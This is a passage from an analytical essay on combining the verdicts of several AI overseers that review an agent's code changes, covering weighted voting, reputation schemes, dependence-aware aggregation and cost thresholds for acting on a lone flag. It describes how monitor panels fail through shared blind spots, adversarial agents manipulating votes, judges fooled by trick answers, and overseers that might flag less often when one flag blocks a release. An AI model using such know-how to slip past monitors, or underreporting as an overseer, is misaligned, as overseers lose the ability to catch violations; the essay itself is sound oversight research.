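Even a complete record of true answers can mislead if it only counts how often an overseer is right. Suppose that 1% of code changes contain a violation, such as a skipped permission check. One overseer approves everything. Another catches 80% of violations but also flags 5% of good changes. Over 10,000 changes, their records look like this:

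| | Always approves | Looks for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 | 0 | 495 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 515 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.85% |
| Weight from accuracy | 4.60 | 2.91 |

The overseer that never objects gets over one and a half times the weight of the one that catches 80% of violations but also objects to 5% of good changes. To match the silent overseer's accuracy while still catching 80% of violations, the second overseer would have to cut its false alarms to about 0.8% of good changes. The weighted majority algorithm has the same problem. It would soon follow the silent overseer and approve everything, and it would still be well within its guaranteed bound, which is only that the panel will not make many more mistakes than the best overseer. The silent overseer counts as the best because it makes the fewest mistakes.

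The weight formula fails here because it assumes that good and bad changes are equally common and that each overseer is equally accurate on both. With separate accuracy rates for good and bad changes, each verdict gets its own weight. A flag from the second overseer has a weight of log(0.80 ÷ 0.05), or 2.77, and its approval has a weight of log(0.95 ÷ 0.20), or 1.56. An approval from the silent overseer has a weight of log(1 ÷ 1), or 0, because that overseer approves every change, good or bad.

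Dawid and Skene's method estimates separate rates for good and bad items, so it avoids this mistake as long as it can distinguish the two. The company then has to set a threshold that accounts for how rare violations are and how serious a miss is.

The same reasoning applies to overseers that specialize in certain kinds of items. Suppose that 5% of code changes affect permissions, and that good and bad changes are equally common. Eight general overseers are each right on 90% of ordinary changes but only 50% of permission changes. A ninth is right on 75% of ordinary changes and 95% of permission changes. Across all changes, each of the eight is 88% accurate and gets a weight of 1.99, while the ninth is 76% accurate and gets 1.15. Weights based only on permission changes would be 0 for each of the eight and 2.94 for the ninth. The ninth overseer's lone flag in the running case would therefore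 decide the vote if accuracy on permission changes were recorded separately, but with a single record it would count for less than any one of the eight approvals.

Separate records need a lot more data. A company that checked 1,000 changes would expect to find only ten violations, and an estimate of an 80% catch rate from ten cases has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Planting known violations among the changes would build a record faster, although overseers may find planted violations easier or harder to catch than real ones. The company must also know which kinds of items to track. It can label changes that affect permissions, but it may have no label for the items in a shared blind spot, because nobody has noticed what those items have in common.

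### Reputation from agreement

Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* is a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and its scores come largely from agreement. Its *beta reputation* keeps two running totals for each agent, α for good outcomes and β for bad ones, both starting at 1. The agent's score is

α ÷ (α + β)

The protocol adds to α when an agent's contribution is accepted or its vote matches the final decision, and to β when the opposite happens. The totals shrink over time, so recent behavior matters more. If the protocol scored the five overseers above on votes alone, without this decay, the copies would reach 99% (101 ÷ 102) after 100 items and the fifth overseer 66% (67 ÷ 102).

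The protocol combines this score with EigenTrust, a method from peer-to-peer networks. EigenTrust builds a table of how much each agent trusts every other, based here on how often they agreed in past reviews. It then repeatedly recalculates each agent's standing, giving more weight to trust from highly trusted agents. This may add useful information when reviewers are independent, but it seems likely to reward copies a second time for agreeing with one another.

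Johnson uses the combined score as the voting weight, within upper and lower limits, instead of converting it to log odds. With the beta score alone, an agent that guesses at random would have a weight of 0.5, more than half the 0.9 given to an agent that is right 90% of the time. The optimal weights would give the random guesser no influence.

Johnson argues that honest agents will tend to earn higher scores than malicious ones, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. The protocol can therefore reinforce an honest majority, but it isn't guaranteed to produce one.

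In a simulation with 100 agents, the protocol did better than simple majority voting. Only 40% of the agents were honest in the milder scenario and 25% in the harsher one. The others included agents that approved everything, copied the most reputable voter, malfunctioned or deliberately manipulated votes. Johnson measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were actually good:

| | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
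|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation improved results by 3.2 percentage points in the milder scenario and 6.9 in the harsher one. This is decent evidence that even consensus feedback can filter out unreliable voters, although the feedback was not pure consensus, since agents also lost reputation if they had approved an entry that a later dispute removed. Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more than reputation in both scenarios and is much simpler.

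The simulation could not show what happens when most agents share a blind spot and a minority is right. Its agents were short programs, not language models, and the honest ones voted according to each entry's true quality, so they shared no systematic error. Johnson says that if every agent uses the same model, that model's biases will pass review under any protocol.

Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 posts from Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the program's own decision 99.5% of the time, against 98.0% for simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched it 95.0% of the time, against 98.2% for simple majority. So reputation seems to help most when there are few votes, which is encouraging for a panel of nine, although Community Notes' decisions are not necessarily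 correct.

The protocol has a dispute process meant to protect dissenters. An agent receives a bonus if its dispute gets an accepted entry removed and a penalty if the dispute fails. But a new group of reviewers decides the dispute, and if they share the first group's blind spot, a correct dissenter will lose the dispute as well as the original vote. Only agents with a high reputation can file a dispute, so an overseer that has lost reputation by dissenting correctly may be unable to file the disputes that could restore it.

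### Reputation from an outside judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, base their scores on results instead of agreement. A team of agents answers a question, and an outside judge or an answer key gives the team a reward between −1 and 1. The system then estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer and updates its credibility:

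new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η controls how quickly scores change. The system can measure contributions with Shapley values, which average the change in reward from adding an agent's answer to each possible subset of the others. This becomes impractical if the agents talk to each other, so the system then uses a judge model to estimate the contributions.

In the main tests, five copies of a small model worked together, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Credibility scores improved accuracy in nearly every combination of model and task, such as from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one agent or four worked against the team, while coordination without scores never exceeded 24%. Reputation based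 on outside results can evidently keep a bad majority from overriding a good minority, which agreement-based scoring could not do.

However, simple majority voting beat the credibility scores on grade-school mathematics. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors in estimating contributions corrupted the scores. When they replaced the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the much weaker Llama 3.2, accuracy on the same task fell by 54%. On a code-completion test, the closest to the running case, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded incorrect programs, although it had a reference solution and the test functions. The credibility-weighted team scored 12% to 16% on this test. That was no better than a single agent chosen after the discussion, and half the score of one that answered without any discussion.

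An outcome-based score is therefore only as reliable as whatever establishes the outcome. If another model does this, the company is in effect scoring its overseers by whether they agree with one more overseer, which may share the panel's blind spot. Ebrahimi and colleagues also concede that it might make more sense to give the task directly to a judge that can grade the team reliably.

The update rule also disadvantages dissenters because it rewards the team as a whole. When the team is wrong, an agent that argued for the right answer can at best keep its old score. Keeping a record of each agent's own verdicts would be fairer to a correct minority.

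### Capping copies of the same model

MiniRep directly addresses the problem of four copies outvoting one better overseer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, limit the total weight of agents built on the same underlying model. For m such agents, the cap is

(largest individual weight) × (1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1))

Three equal copies count as 1.11 agents, and four count as 1.15. If the weights were based on true accuracies, the four copies in the example would have a combined weight of about 0.97 instead of 3.39, and the fifth overseer, with a weight of 2.20, would outvote them.

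The cap depends on knowing which model each agent uses, and a company usually knows this about its own overseers. But different models can also share errors, as Kohli's most correlated pairs did, and MiniRep would treat each of those pairs as two separate sources.

The system also needs to score agents when it doesn't have the true answers. It gives each answer a support score, based mainly on how closely the answer agrees with the others, after grouping agents by model so that copies of the same model don't raise each other's scores. It then combines this with a score from a small model trained to recognize correct answers, which normally makes up three quarters of the result. If an answer has strong support but the small model scores it low, the small model's share drops to about 64%. This limits how much one bad score can hurt a correct answer, but it also helps a wrong answer that many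 agents share. The small model isn't a fully independent check either, because its input includes the number of agents behind each answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents drawn from seven models on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and labeling emotions. In the attacked runs, an adversary controlled up to three agents. Some attacks coordinated on a wrong answer, others built up a good reputation first, and others made small changes to otherwise honest work. The results for mathematics and programming, in percent correct, include two of the five schemes that relied only on an agent's history:

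| | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, all ten | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 |
| Equal votes, random seven | 56.3 | 43.5 | 78.8 | 56.1 |
| Beta reputation | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| EigenTrust | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

Under attack, beta reputation beat equal votes by about 11 percentage points in mathematics and 22 in programming. This is the best reason to use reputation when some overseers may be compromised. Without an attack, all five history-only schemes did worse than equal votes on both tasks. This is partly because they used only seven of the ten agents, but they also did slightly worse than equal votes among seven agents picked at random. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. In labeling emotions, four of the five schemes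 beat equal votes when only exactly correct answers counted, but none did when partly correct answers earned some credit. Reputation weights therefore may not help a company whose overseers are all honest.

Checking each answer before the vote, which the other schemes do not do, probably accounts for much of MiniRep's advantage in mathematics. The experiments compared complete systems, so they can't show how much the cap on copies contributed.

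MiniRep could also penalize a correct dissenter more severely than the simpler schemes. It flags agents that may be under an attacker's control, partly on the basis of disagreement with the others. Usually the small model must also rate the agent's answer as likely to be wrong. But an answer that most other agents share can qualify for an exemption that a lone dissent cannot. A flagged agent loses nearly all its influence on that task and most of it on at least the next three. In the mathematics runs with attack types included in the detector's training, it flagged about 35% of the answers that an attacker had altered and 9% of those that no attacker had touched. Some of that 9% were ordinary mistakes, and discounting them did no harm, but the published rates do not separate these from correct answers that few other agents had reached.

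## Voting rules that allow for shared errors

Reputation weights set how much each vote counts, but most don't account for which overseers tend to err together. Several newer rules do, and most of these need only the votes as input. They can recover a useful amount of accuracy when overseers share errors in a regular way, but not when a panel that is wrong votes exactly as it would if it were right.

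### When nine approvals are worse than eight

Suppose 10% of items contain a violation, and each of nine overseers misses 30% of violations and approves 90% of good items. If their verdicts are conditionally independent, the chance that an item contains a violation after all nine approve it is

(0.1 × 0.3⁹) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3⁹ + 0.9 × 0.9⁹), or about 0.0006%

Suppose that 2% of the time, on good and bad items alike, a common fault makes all nine approve. For example, the software that feeds them the code might cut off the end of a long file. The chance that all nine approve a given violation then rises from about 0.002% to just over 2%. The chance that a unanimously approved item is a violation becomes about 0.55%, nearly 1,000 times what it would be if their errors were independent.

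Adding overseers eventually makes unanimous approval less reassuring. The risk that an approved item is bad is 3.7% after one approval and 0.41% after five, but it rises to 0.55% after nine and 1.6% after 20, and with enough overseers it returns to the original 10%. If each overseer flags a tenth of good items, even a good item rarely gets 50 approvals in a row. The shared fault then becomes the likelier explanation, and approvals caused by the fault are not evidence that the item is good.

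In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. In their example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of line-ups, some bias makes witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges condemned him.

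In the example with nine overseers, a single flag rules out the common fault, so the risk after an eight-to-one vote for approval is 0.012%, far lower than after a unanimous one. The result is different if the fault affects only eight overseers and the ninth judges normally. If only the ninth flags an item, the risk is 3.4%. A second flag, from one of the other eight, lowers the risk to 0.25% because it rules out the fault. A weighted vote with positive weights cannot reproduce this drop, because another flag always strengthens the case against the item.

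### Counting pairs of votes

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, propose a rule that can count pairs of votes as well as single ones. It uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up with one another. As before, xᵢ is 1 if overseer i flags an item and 0 if it approves. For bad items, the model assigns each pattern of votes a probability proportional to

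exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The first sum runs over the overseers and the second over pairs of them. A separate set of numbers describes good items.

The *field* hᵢ is overseer i's own tendency to flag, measured as the log-odds that it flags an item when all the others approve. The *coupling* Wᵢⱼ is how much those log-odds rise if overseer j flags the item. If the coupling is positive, the two tend to flag together, and if it is negative, a flag from either makes a flag from the other less likely. If all the couplings are zero, the overseers are conditionally independent.

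The best rule compares how well the two sets of numbers explain the votes. It flags the item when

c + Σ (hᵢ for bad − hᵢ for good) xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢⱼ for bad − Wᵢⱼ for good) xᵢxⱼ ≥ 0

where c is a constant that reflects, among other things, how common bad items are. If the couplings are the same for good and bad items, the second sum disappears and the best rule is still a weighted vote. Its weights differ from the usual ones, though, because they allow for redundancy. Take the four copies from the discussion of reputation, each of which had a weight of 0.85. As the coupling between four such overseers grows and they turn into copies, each one's weight shrinks toward a quarter of that, so together they count as one. If the couplings differ between good and bad items, no weighted vote is best, because the amount of agreement is itself evidence.

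In one of the paper's examples, three judges vote on an item. For one pattern of votes, assuming independence gives a 97% chance that the item belongs to class 1, when the true chance is 4%. That pattern occurs on only about 0.25% of items. Over all patterns, assuming independence raises the error rate from about 14% to 16%. The example is artificial because two of the three judges are wrong most of the time.

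### Two theorems about very large panels

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that ignoring dependence can be costly however many judges there are. Let sᵢ be +1 for a flag and −1 for an approval, and let m be the average of the n votes. In their first theorem, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

exp(β n m² ÷ 2)

where β is the strength of the pull toward agreement. On good items β is below 1, and a large panel splits about evenly. On bad items β is above 1, and a large panel settles mostly on one side, but it is equally likely to be either side. Each judge therefore flags half of the good items and half of the bad ones, so no single vote contains any information. If a share b of items is bad, the error rates are

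assuming independence: min(b, 1 − b) for every n
best rule: approaches 0 as n grows

The first rule can rely only on how common bad items are. The best rule flags an item whenever the panel's vote is lopsided in either direction.

The second theorem makes the judges individually useful. A steady push toward approval on good items means that each judge flags fewer than half of them. On bad items, a weak push toward flagging means that a large panel settles on flagging with probability p, which is above one half, and on approving with probability 1 − p. Each judge flags more than half of the bad items overall. The theorem also requires that flags be rarer on a bad item that the panel gets wrong than on a typical good item. As n grows,

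assuming independence: error approaches b(1 − p)
best rule: error approaches 0

For example, suppose 20% of a large panel flags a typical good item. Nine in ten bad items are each flagged by 90% of the panel, but the rest are flagged by only 10%. A rule that assumes independence misses the bad items with few flags. The best rule catches them, because 10% is well below the share that would flag a typical good item.

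Nine overseers are too few for this to work well. If votes are independent within each of these situations and 10% of items are bad, an item that nobody flags has about a 3% chance of being bad. The best rule would still approve it, unless the company considers misses much worse than false alarms. With a small panel, the company still benefits from knowing that the risk is about 3%, when the usual calculation puts it near zero.

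### Six judges and three tasks

The Ising model did well on real votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, judge whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The method estimated the fields and couplings from the votes alone, by a more elaborate version of the back-and-forth procedure of Dawid and Skene. The accuracies, in percent, were:

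| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80 | 69 | 60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82 | 72 | 61 |
| Ising, same couplings for both classes | 88 | 77 | 64 |
| Ising, separate couplings | 90 | 79 | 68 |

The most flexible rule beat simple majority by 8 to 10 percentage points, and most of that gain came from modeling dependence. This result is more encouraging than those from Kohli's tests, in which weights that assumed independence recovered almost nothing.

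The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team tuned the method's settings by hand for best performance, which is hard to do without some true answers. The method also needs a lot of votes. Separate couplings require estimating 42 fields and couplings with six judges and 90 with nine. The team used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. A company reviewing thousands of code changes could collect that many, but rare kinds of violation would barely affect the estimates.

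### Hidden causes of agreement

Couplings describe which judges agree but not why. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the reasons. Judges might give an essay high scores because it is good or because it is long. If length sways most of them, their scores rise together, and averaging does not remove the effect.

CARE first measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together after allowing for the other judges. It separates these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, and broader patterns that a small number of hidden causes can explain. It then picks one hidden cause as true quality and uses it to score the items. For yes-or-no verdicts, a second version sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden causes are fixed, and measures how votes vary together across all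 three.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small models as judges. They report that it cut error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting, on a dataset where majority voting did worst. On the same dataset, it cut error by about 8% compared with the best alternative. CARE beat the best alternative on all six datasets with numerical scores, by between 3% and 25%.

The version designed for yes-or-no verdicts or preferences beat majority voting on all six datasets of that kind, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 81.4% on one set of summaries. The version for numerical scores did worse than majority voting on three of these six datasets, with 54.3% accuracy against 62.6% on one of them. A company with no true answers to test against would have to choose between the versions on theoretical grounds.

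One experiment tested a fault similar to the common one in the example above. AI judges can be tricked into marking meaningless answers as correct, such as a lone punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of such answers, depending on the trick. CARE accepted none for two of the six tricks and 37% to 50% for the other four. Every answer in this test was wrong, so the result does not show how many good answers CARE would have rejected.

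CARE's weak point is how it decides which hidden cause is quality. By default, it picks the one that explains the most shared variation, which is reasonable if judges agree mostly because they recognize good work. But if eight overseers approve code mainly when it resembles standard, safe code, CARE could treat that resemblance as quality and discount a ninth overseer that checks permissions. Zhao and colleagues recognize that the default can fail, and suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right cause.

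### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach is to ask each overseer for a second piece of information. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people did not help, because both groups were about equally confident.

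The team also asked people to predict how others would vote. Those who voted "yes" expected almost everyone to agree with them, and even those who voted "no" expected most people to vote "yes". The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share of the vote. The *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here was "no".

The theory behind the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, only 60% vote yes, which is below the average prediction, so no gets more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that with ideal respondents and a very large sample, people on average underestimate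 the vote for the correct answer, unless everyone votes for it.

They also prove that no rule can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone. In their example, two thirds of people vote yes on each of two questions. On both questions, yes voters are two-thirds sure and no voters are five-sixths sure. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, but people's responses differ only in their predictions of how others will vote.

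Across 490 items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. It also helped when art professionals judged whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. These numbers are nearly the same as in the earlier example of nine overseers and hard items. The rule mostly corrected the professionals' bias toward low prices by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

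The rule works only if an expert minority knows the truth and realizes that most others do not. In the running case, the ninth overseer would have to spot the skipped permission check and expect the other eight to miss it. The rule also cannot overturn a unanimous verdict, because nobody can predict that an answer will get more than 100% of the vote.

A panel of nine also causes a different problem, because the rule's guarantee is for large samples and offers little protection on a panel this small. In the first eight-to-one example, the overseers are independent, each flags 80% of bad changes and 5% of good ones, and 1% of changes are bad. If one overseer flags a change and all nine make ideal predictions, their predictions of the share of the panel that will flag it average 6.3%. The actual share is higher, at one in nine or 11.1%, so the rule classifies the change as bad, although the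 chance that it is bad is below one in a million. In effect, one flag would block any change, as under a 1-of-9 rule.

### Five models and 25 answers each

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules like these work for language models, using five open models (Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B). The questions had two possible answers each and came from four sets, covering facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two levels of randomness. The team also pooled the five models' answers, which gave 125 votes per question.

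They compared five rules:

- simple majority
- the single most confident answer
- votes weighted by stated confidence
- votes weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- the surprisingly popular rule

None of the five consistently beat a single answer. The table gives some of the results for repeated answers from one model, in percent correct:

| Model | Facts: single answer | Facts: majority | Facts: surprisingly popular | Forecasts: single answer | Forecasts: majority | Forecasts: surprisingly popular |
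|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 52.6 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 49.3 | 45.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.0 |

Each of these sets had only 100 questions, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The forecasts are also a poor test of whether voting suppresses correct minorities. The models did no better than a coin toss, so there may have been no knowledge to recover. The 25 answers from one model are also unlikely to include an expert minority, because they all draw on the same knowledge. Raising the randomness changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

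The commonsense results look odd because GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers only 38.9%. A drop that large would require many close votes, yet the most common answer on this set hardly ever changed with the level of randomness. A problem in how the software read the models' responses might explain the drop.

The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test whose creators kept only questions that leading models had failed. The team got 80% of these questions right by reversing the surprisingly popular rule and choosing the answer it rejected, which means the rule itself usually picked the wrong answer. On the other sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance, so a company could not reverse the rule everywhere.

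This result comes from only 35 questions, chosen in a way that makes models look worse than chance. An appendix also reports large gains from the rule on the same questions. Both could be true if the rule beat majority voting but was still usually wrong. Still, a company would need such a rule precisely for the questions that most models get wrong.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found that the surprisingly popular rule was no better than majority voting for language models. It attributes this to capable models having less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame errors that the models share. Neither result gives a company much reason to rely on the rule.

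Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge was the only cause of agreement by giving models 10,000 random 32-character strings and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with a kappa of up to 0.35. The team attributes this to similar biases in the models, but a simpler possibility is that models favor a letter that appears in the string.

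Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that the models predicted how the group would vote much better than they judged whether their own answers were right. The researchers therefore propose using predicted agreement to decide which questions need an outside check, rather than to pick the answer.

### What the votes cannot settle

Agreement among different models can improve accuracy, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' conclusion that polling models cannot substitute for verification goes too far if it is applied to every kind of voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used such agreement to choose among 12 candidate solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. On a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised accuracy from 36.7%, achieved by picking Qwen's most common answer, to 56.7%, the highest possible with those candidates. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so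 models that make independent errors will rarely agree on one. Overseers that can only flag or approve do not have this advantage.

The same work used three measured quantities to predict how accurate the consensus would be on seven benchmarks. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, without fitting the formula to each benchmark. Together with the gains from the Ising model and CARE, this is good evidence that shared errors can be regular enough to model. A company that reviews similar items every day with the same overseers should probably try such a method. It would need to re-estimate the pattern of shared errors whenever it replaced an overseer or the agent began doing a different kind of work.

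But some shared errors can't be detected from the votes. In the example with nine overseers, the common fault produced a few extra unanimous approvals. Suppose instead that there is no fault, but 2% of items are good changes so simple that every overseer approves them, and the remaining items are like those in the original example. Every pattern of votes would be exactly as common as it was with the fault, but the risk after unanimous approval would be about 0.0005% instead of 0.55%. No rule that uses only the votes can distinguish these two situations, however many items it analyzes.

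A company could distinguish them by checking a random sample of unanimously approved items. If the risk were 0.55%, it would find about one violation in every 180 checks, and it would need about 540 clean checks in a row to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests for shared errors more directly by measuring how often judges miss the same deliberately corrupted factual claims, then checks high-risk approvals against evidence. This should take far fewer checks than random sampling, but it can reveal only blind spots that resemble the corruptions tested.

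## When one alarm should be enough

After a company estimates how likely an item is to be bad, it has to decide whether that likelihood is high enough to act on. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a single flag can justify acting, even when the flag is probably wrong.

### The cost threshold

Let q be the probability that an action is a violation, given all the verdicts. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right decision. If the company acts on the alarm, its expected loss is (1 − q)F, because it is wrong whenever the action is good. If it ignores the alarm, its expected loss is qM. Acting is cheaper when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which rearranges to

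q > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act on an alarm when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%, and the company should act on many alarms that are probably false.

In the first eight-to-one example, the chance of a bad change was 3.3% if the eight overseers who raised no flag were near copies of each other. That is above the 1% threshold, so the company should act on the lone flag. If all nine overseers are independent, the chance is below 1% and the company should not act. The company therefore needs to know roughly how far the overseers share errors, as well as the costs.

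### When two reviewers disagree

The simplest version of the choice has two reviewers. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead if either reviewer approves it, with a hierarchy, in which both must approve. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, independently of the other, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the polyarchy and p² in the hierarchy. The polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects, and the hierarchy rejects more good ones.

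For a panel of overseers, the hierarchy corresponds to letting one flag stop an action. Suppose 1% of actions are violations, and two independent overseers each flag 40% of violations and 2% of good actions. If an action is stopped only when both flag it, the pair stops 16% of violations and almost no good actions. If one flag is enough, the pair stops 64% of violations and about 4% of good actions.

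Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two organizations differ only in what they do when the reviewers disagree. In 10,000 actions, these two overseers would disagree on 48 of the 100 violations and 388 of the 9,900 good actions. Requiring both approvals blocks all of these disputed actions, so it is better if a miss is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Why majority rule is rarely the best rule

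Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, extended the theory of optimal voting to cases in which the two mistakes have different costs and voters are better at spotting one kind of item than the other. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a short proof that the best rule for independent voters is still a weighted vote. Let dᵢ be the chance that overseer i flags a bad item, fᵢ the chance that it flags a good one, and b the share of items that are bad. The panel should flag an item when

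Σ wᵢxᵢ > log[(1 − b)F ÷ (bM)] + Σ log[(1 − fᵢ) ÷ (1 − dᵢ)]

where xᵢ is 1 for a flag and 0 for an approval, and each weight is

wᵢ = log[dᵢ(1 − fᵢ) ÷ (fᵢ(1 − dᵢ))]

The first term on the right raises the threshold when bad items are rare or false alarms do a lot of harm, and lowers it when misses do a lot of harm. The second term accounts for the approvals. If the overseers usually catch bad items, their approvals are good evidence that an item is fine, so the panel needs more flags to outweigh them.

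If all the overseers have the same error rates, their weights are equal and the best rule is a k-of-n rule. This rule is a simple majority when half the items are bad, the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, and overseers are as accurate on bad items as on good ones. Other combinations produce a majority rule only when their asymmetries cancel out.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that approval should take more than a majority if reviewers are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, and if bad projects put more money at risk overall than good ones would earn. Panels that guard against rare violations often meet the first condition. They meet the second only if a missed violation does enough harm to make up for how seldom violations occur.

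Even the best voting rule discards information, because an overseer that is 51% sure casts the same vote as one that is 99% sure. *When Is Voting Optimal?* (Ben-Yashar and Danziger, 2014) shows that asking each member for a probability and combining the odds works better. In a symmetric case, a simple majority does equally well only if all members are equally accurate and their confidence never varies. Combining odds assumes that members know how sure they should be, and in tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, weighting language models' votes by their stated confidence did not reliably help.

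All these calculations also assume the overseers' error rates stay the same when the rule changes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) found that reviewers who choose their own standards should be more lenient in a hierarchy, where someone else must also approve. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that if an equal-weight rule isn't the best of its kind, at least one member can improve the result by sometimes voting against its own judgment. An AI overseer that knows one flag will stop a release might therefore flag less often. A company could leave the rule out of the overseers' instructions, or measure their error rates again after changing the rule.

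### Nine overseers and 10,000 actions

Suppose nine overseers judge 10,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. Each overseer has these same error rates, catching 40% of violations and flagging 2% of good actions, and their errors are independent.

| Flags required | Violations caught | False alarms | Chance of a violation at exactly this many flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1,646 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 130 | 11.5% |
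| 3 | 77 | 6 | 81% |
| 4 | 52 | 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 5 (majority) | 27 | 0.004 | 99.98% |

A majority vote misses 73 of the 100 violations, although at least one overseer flagged 72 of those. Each overseer catches only 40% of violations, so usually fewer than five of the nine flag a given violation, and the majority rule discards their flags. The overseers' errors are independent, so shared blind spots don't explain the misses.

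The last column shows which rule is best, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the company should act on three flags. It should act on two if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, and on one if it is more than about 250 times as bad. Waiting for a majority would make sense only if a false alarm were at least 139 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to imagine for a safeguard.

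Now suppose that on half of the violations, only one overseer can see the problem, as may have happened with the skipped permission check. That overseer still flags 40% of them, while the other eight treat them like good actions and flag 2%. The false alarms stay the same, but the panel catches fewer violations:

| Flags required | Caught if all nine can see every violation | Caught if only one can see half of them |
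|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 74 |
| 2 | 93 | 50 |
| 5 (majority) | 27 | 13 |

The two-flag rule now misses half of all violations, though it looked like a good compromise in the first case. It catches about three of the 50 violations that only one overseer can see, and a majority vote catches almost none. The one-flag rule catches about 24 of them, including four or five caught only because an overseer that couldn't see the problem flagged the action by chance.

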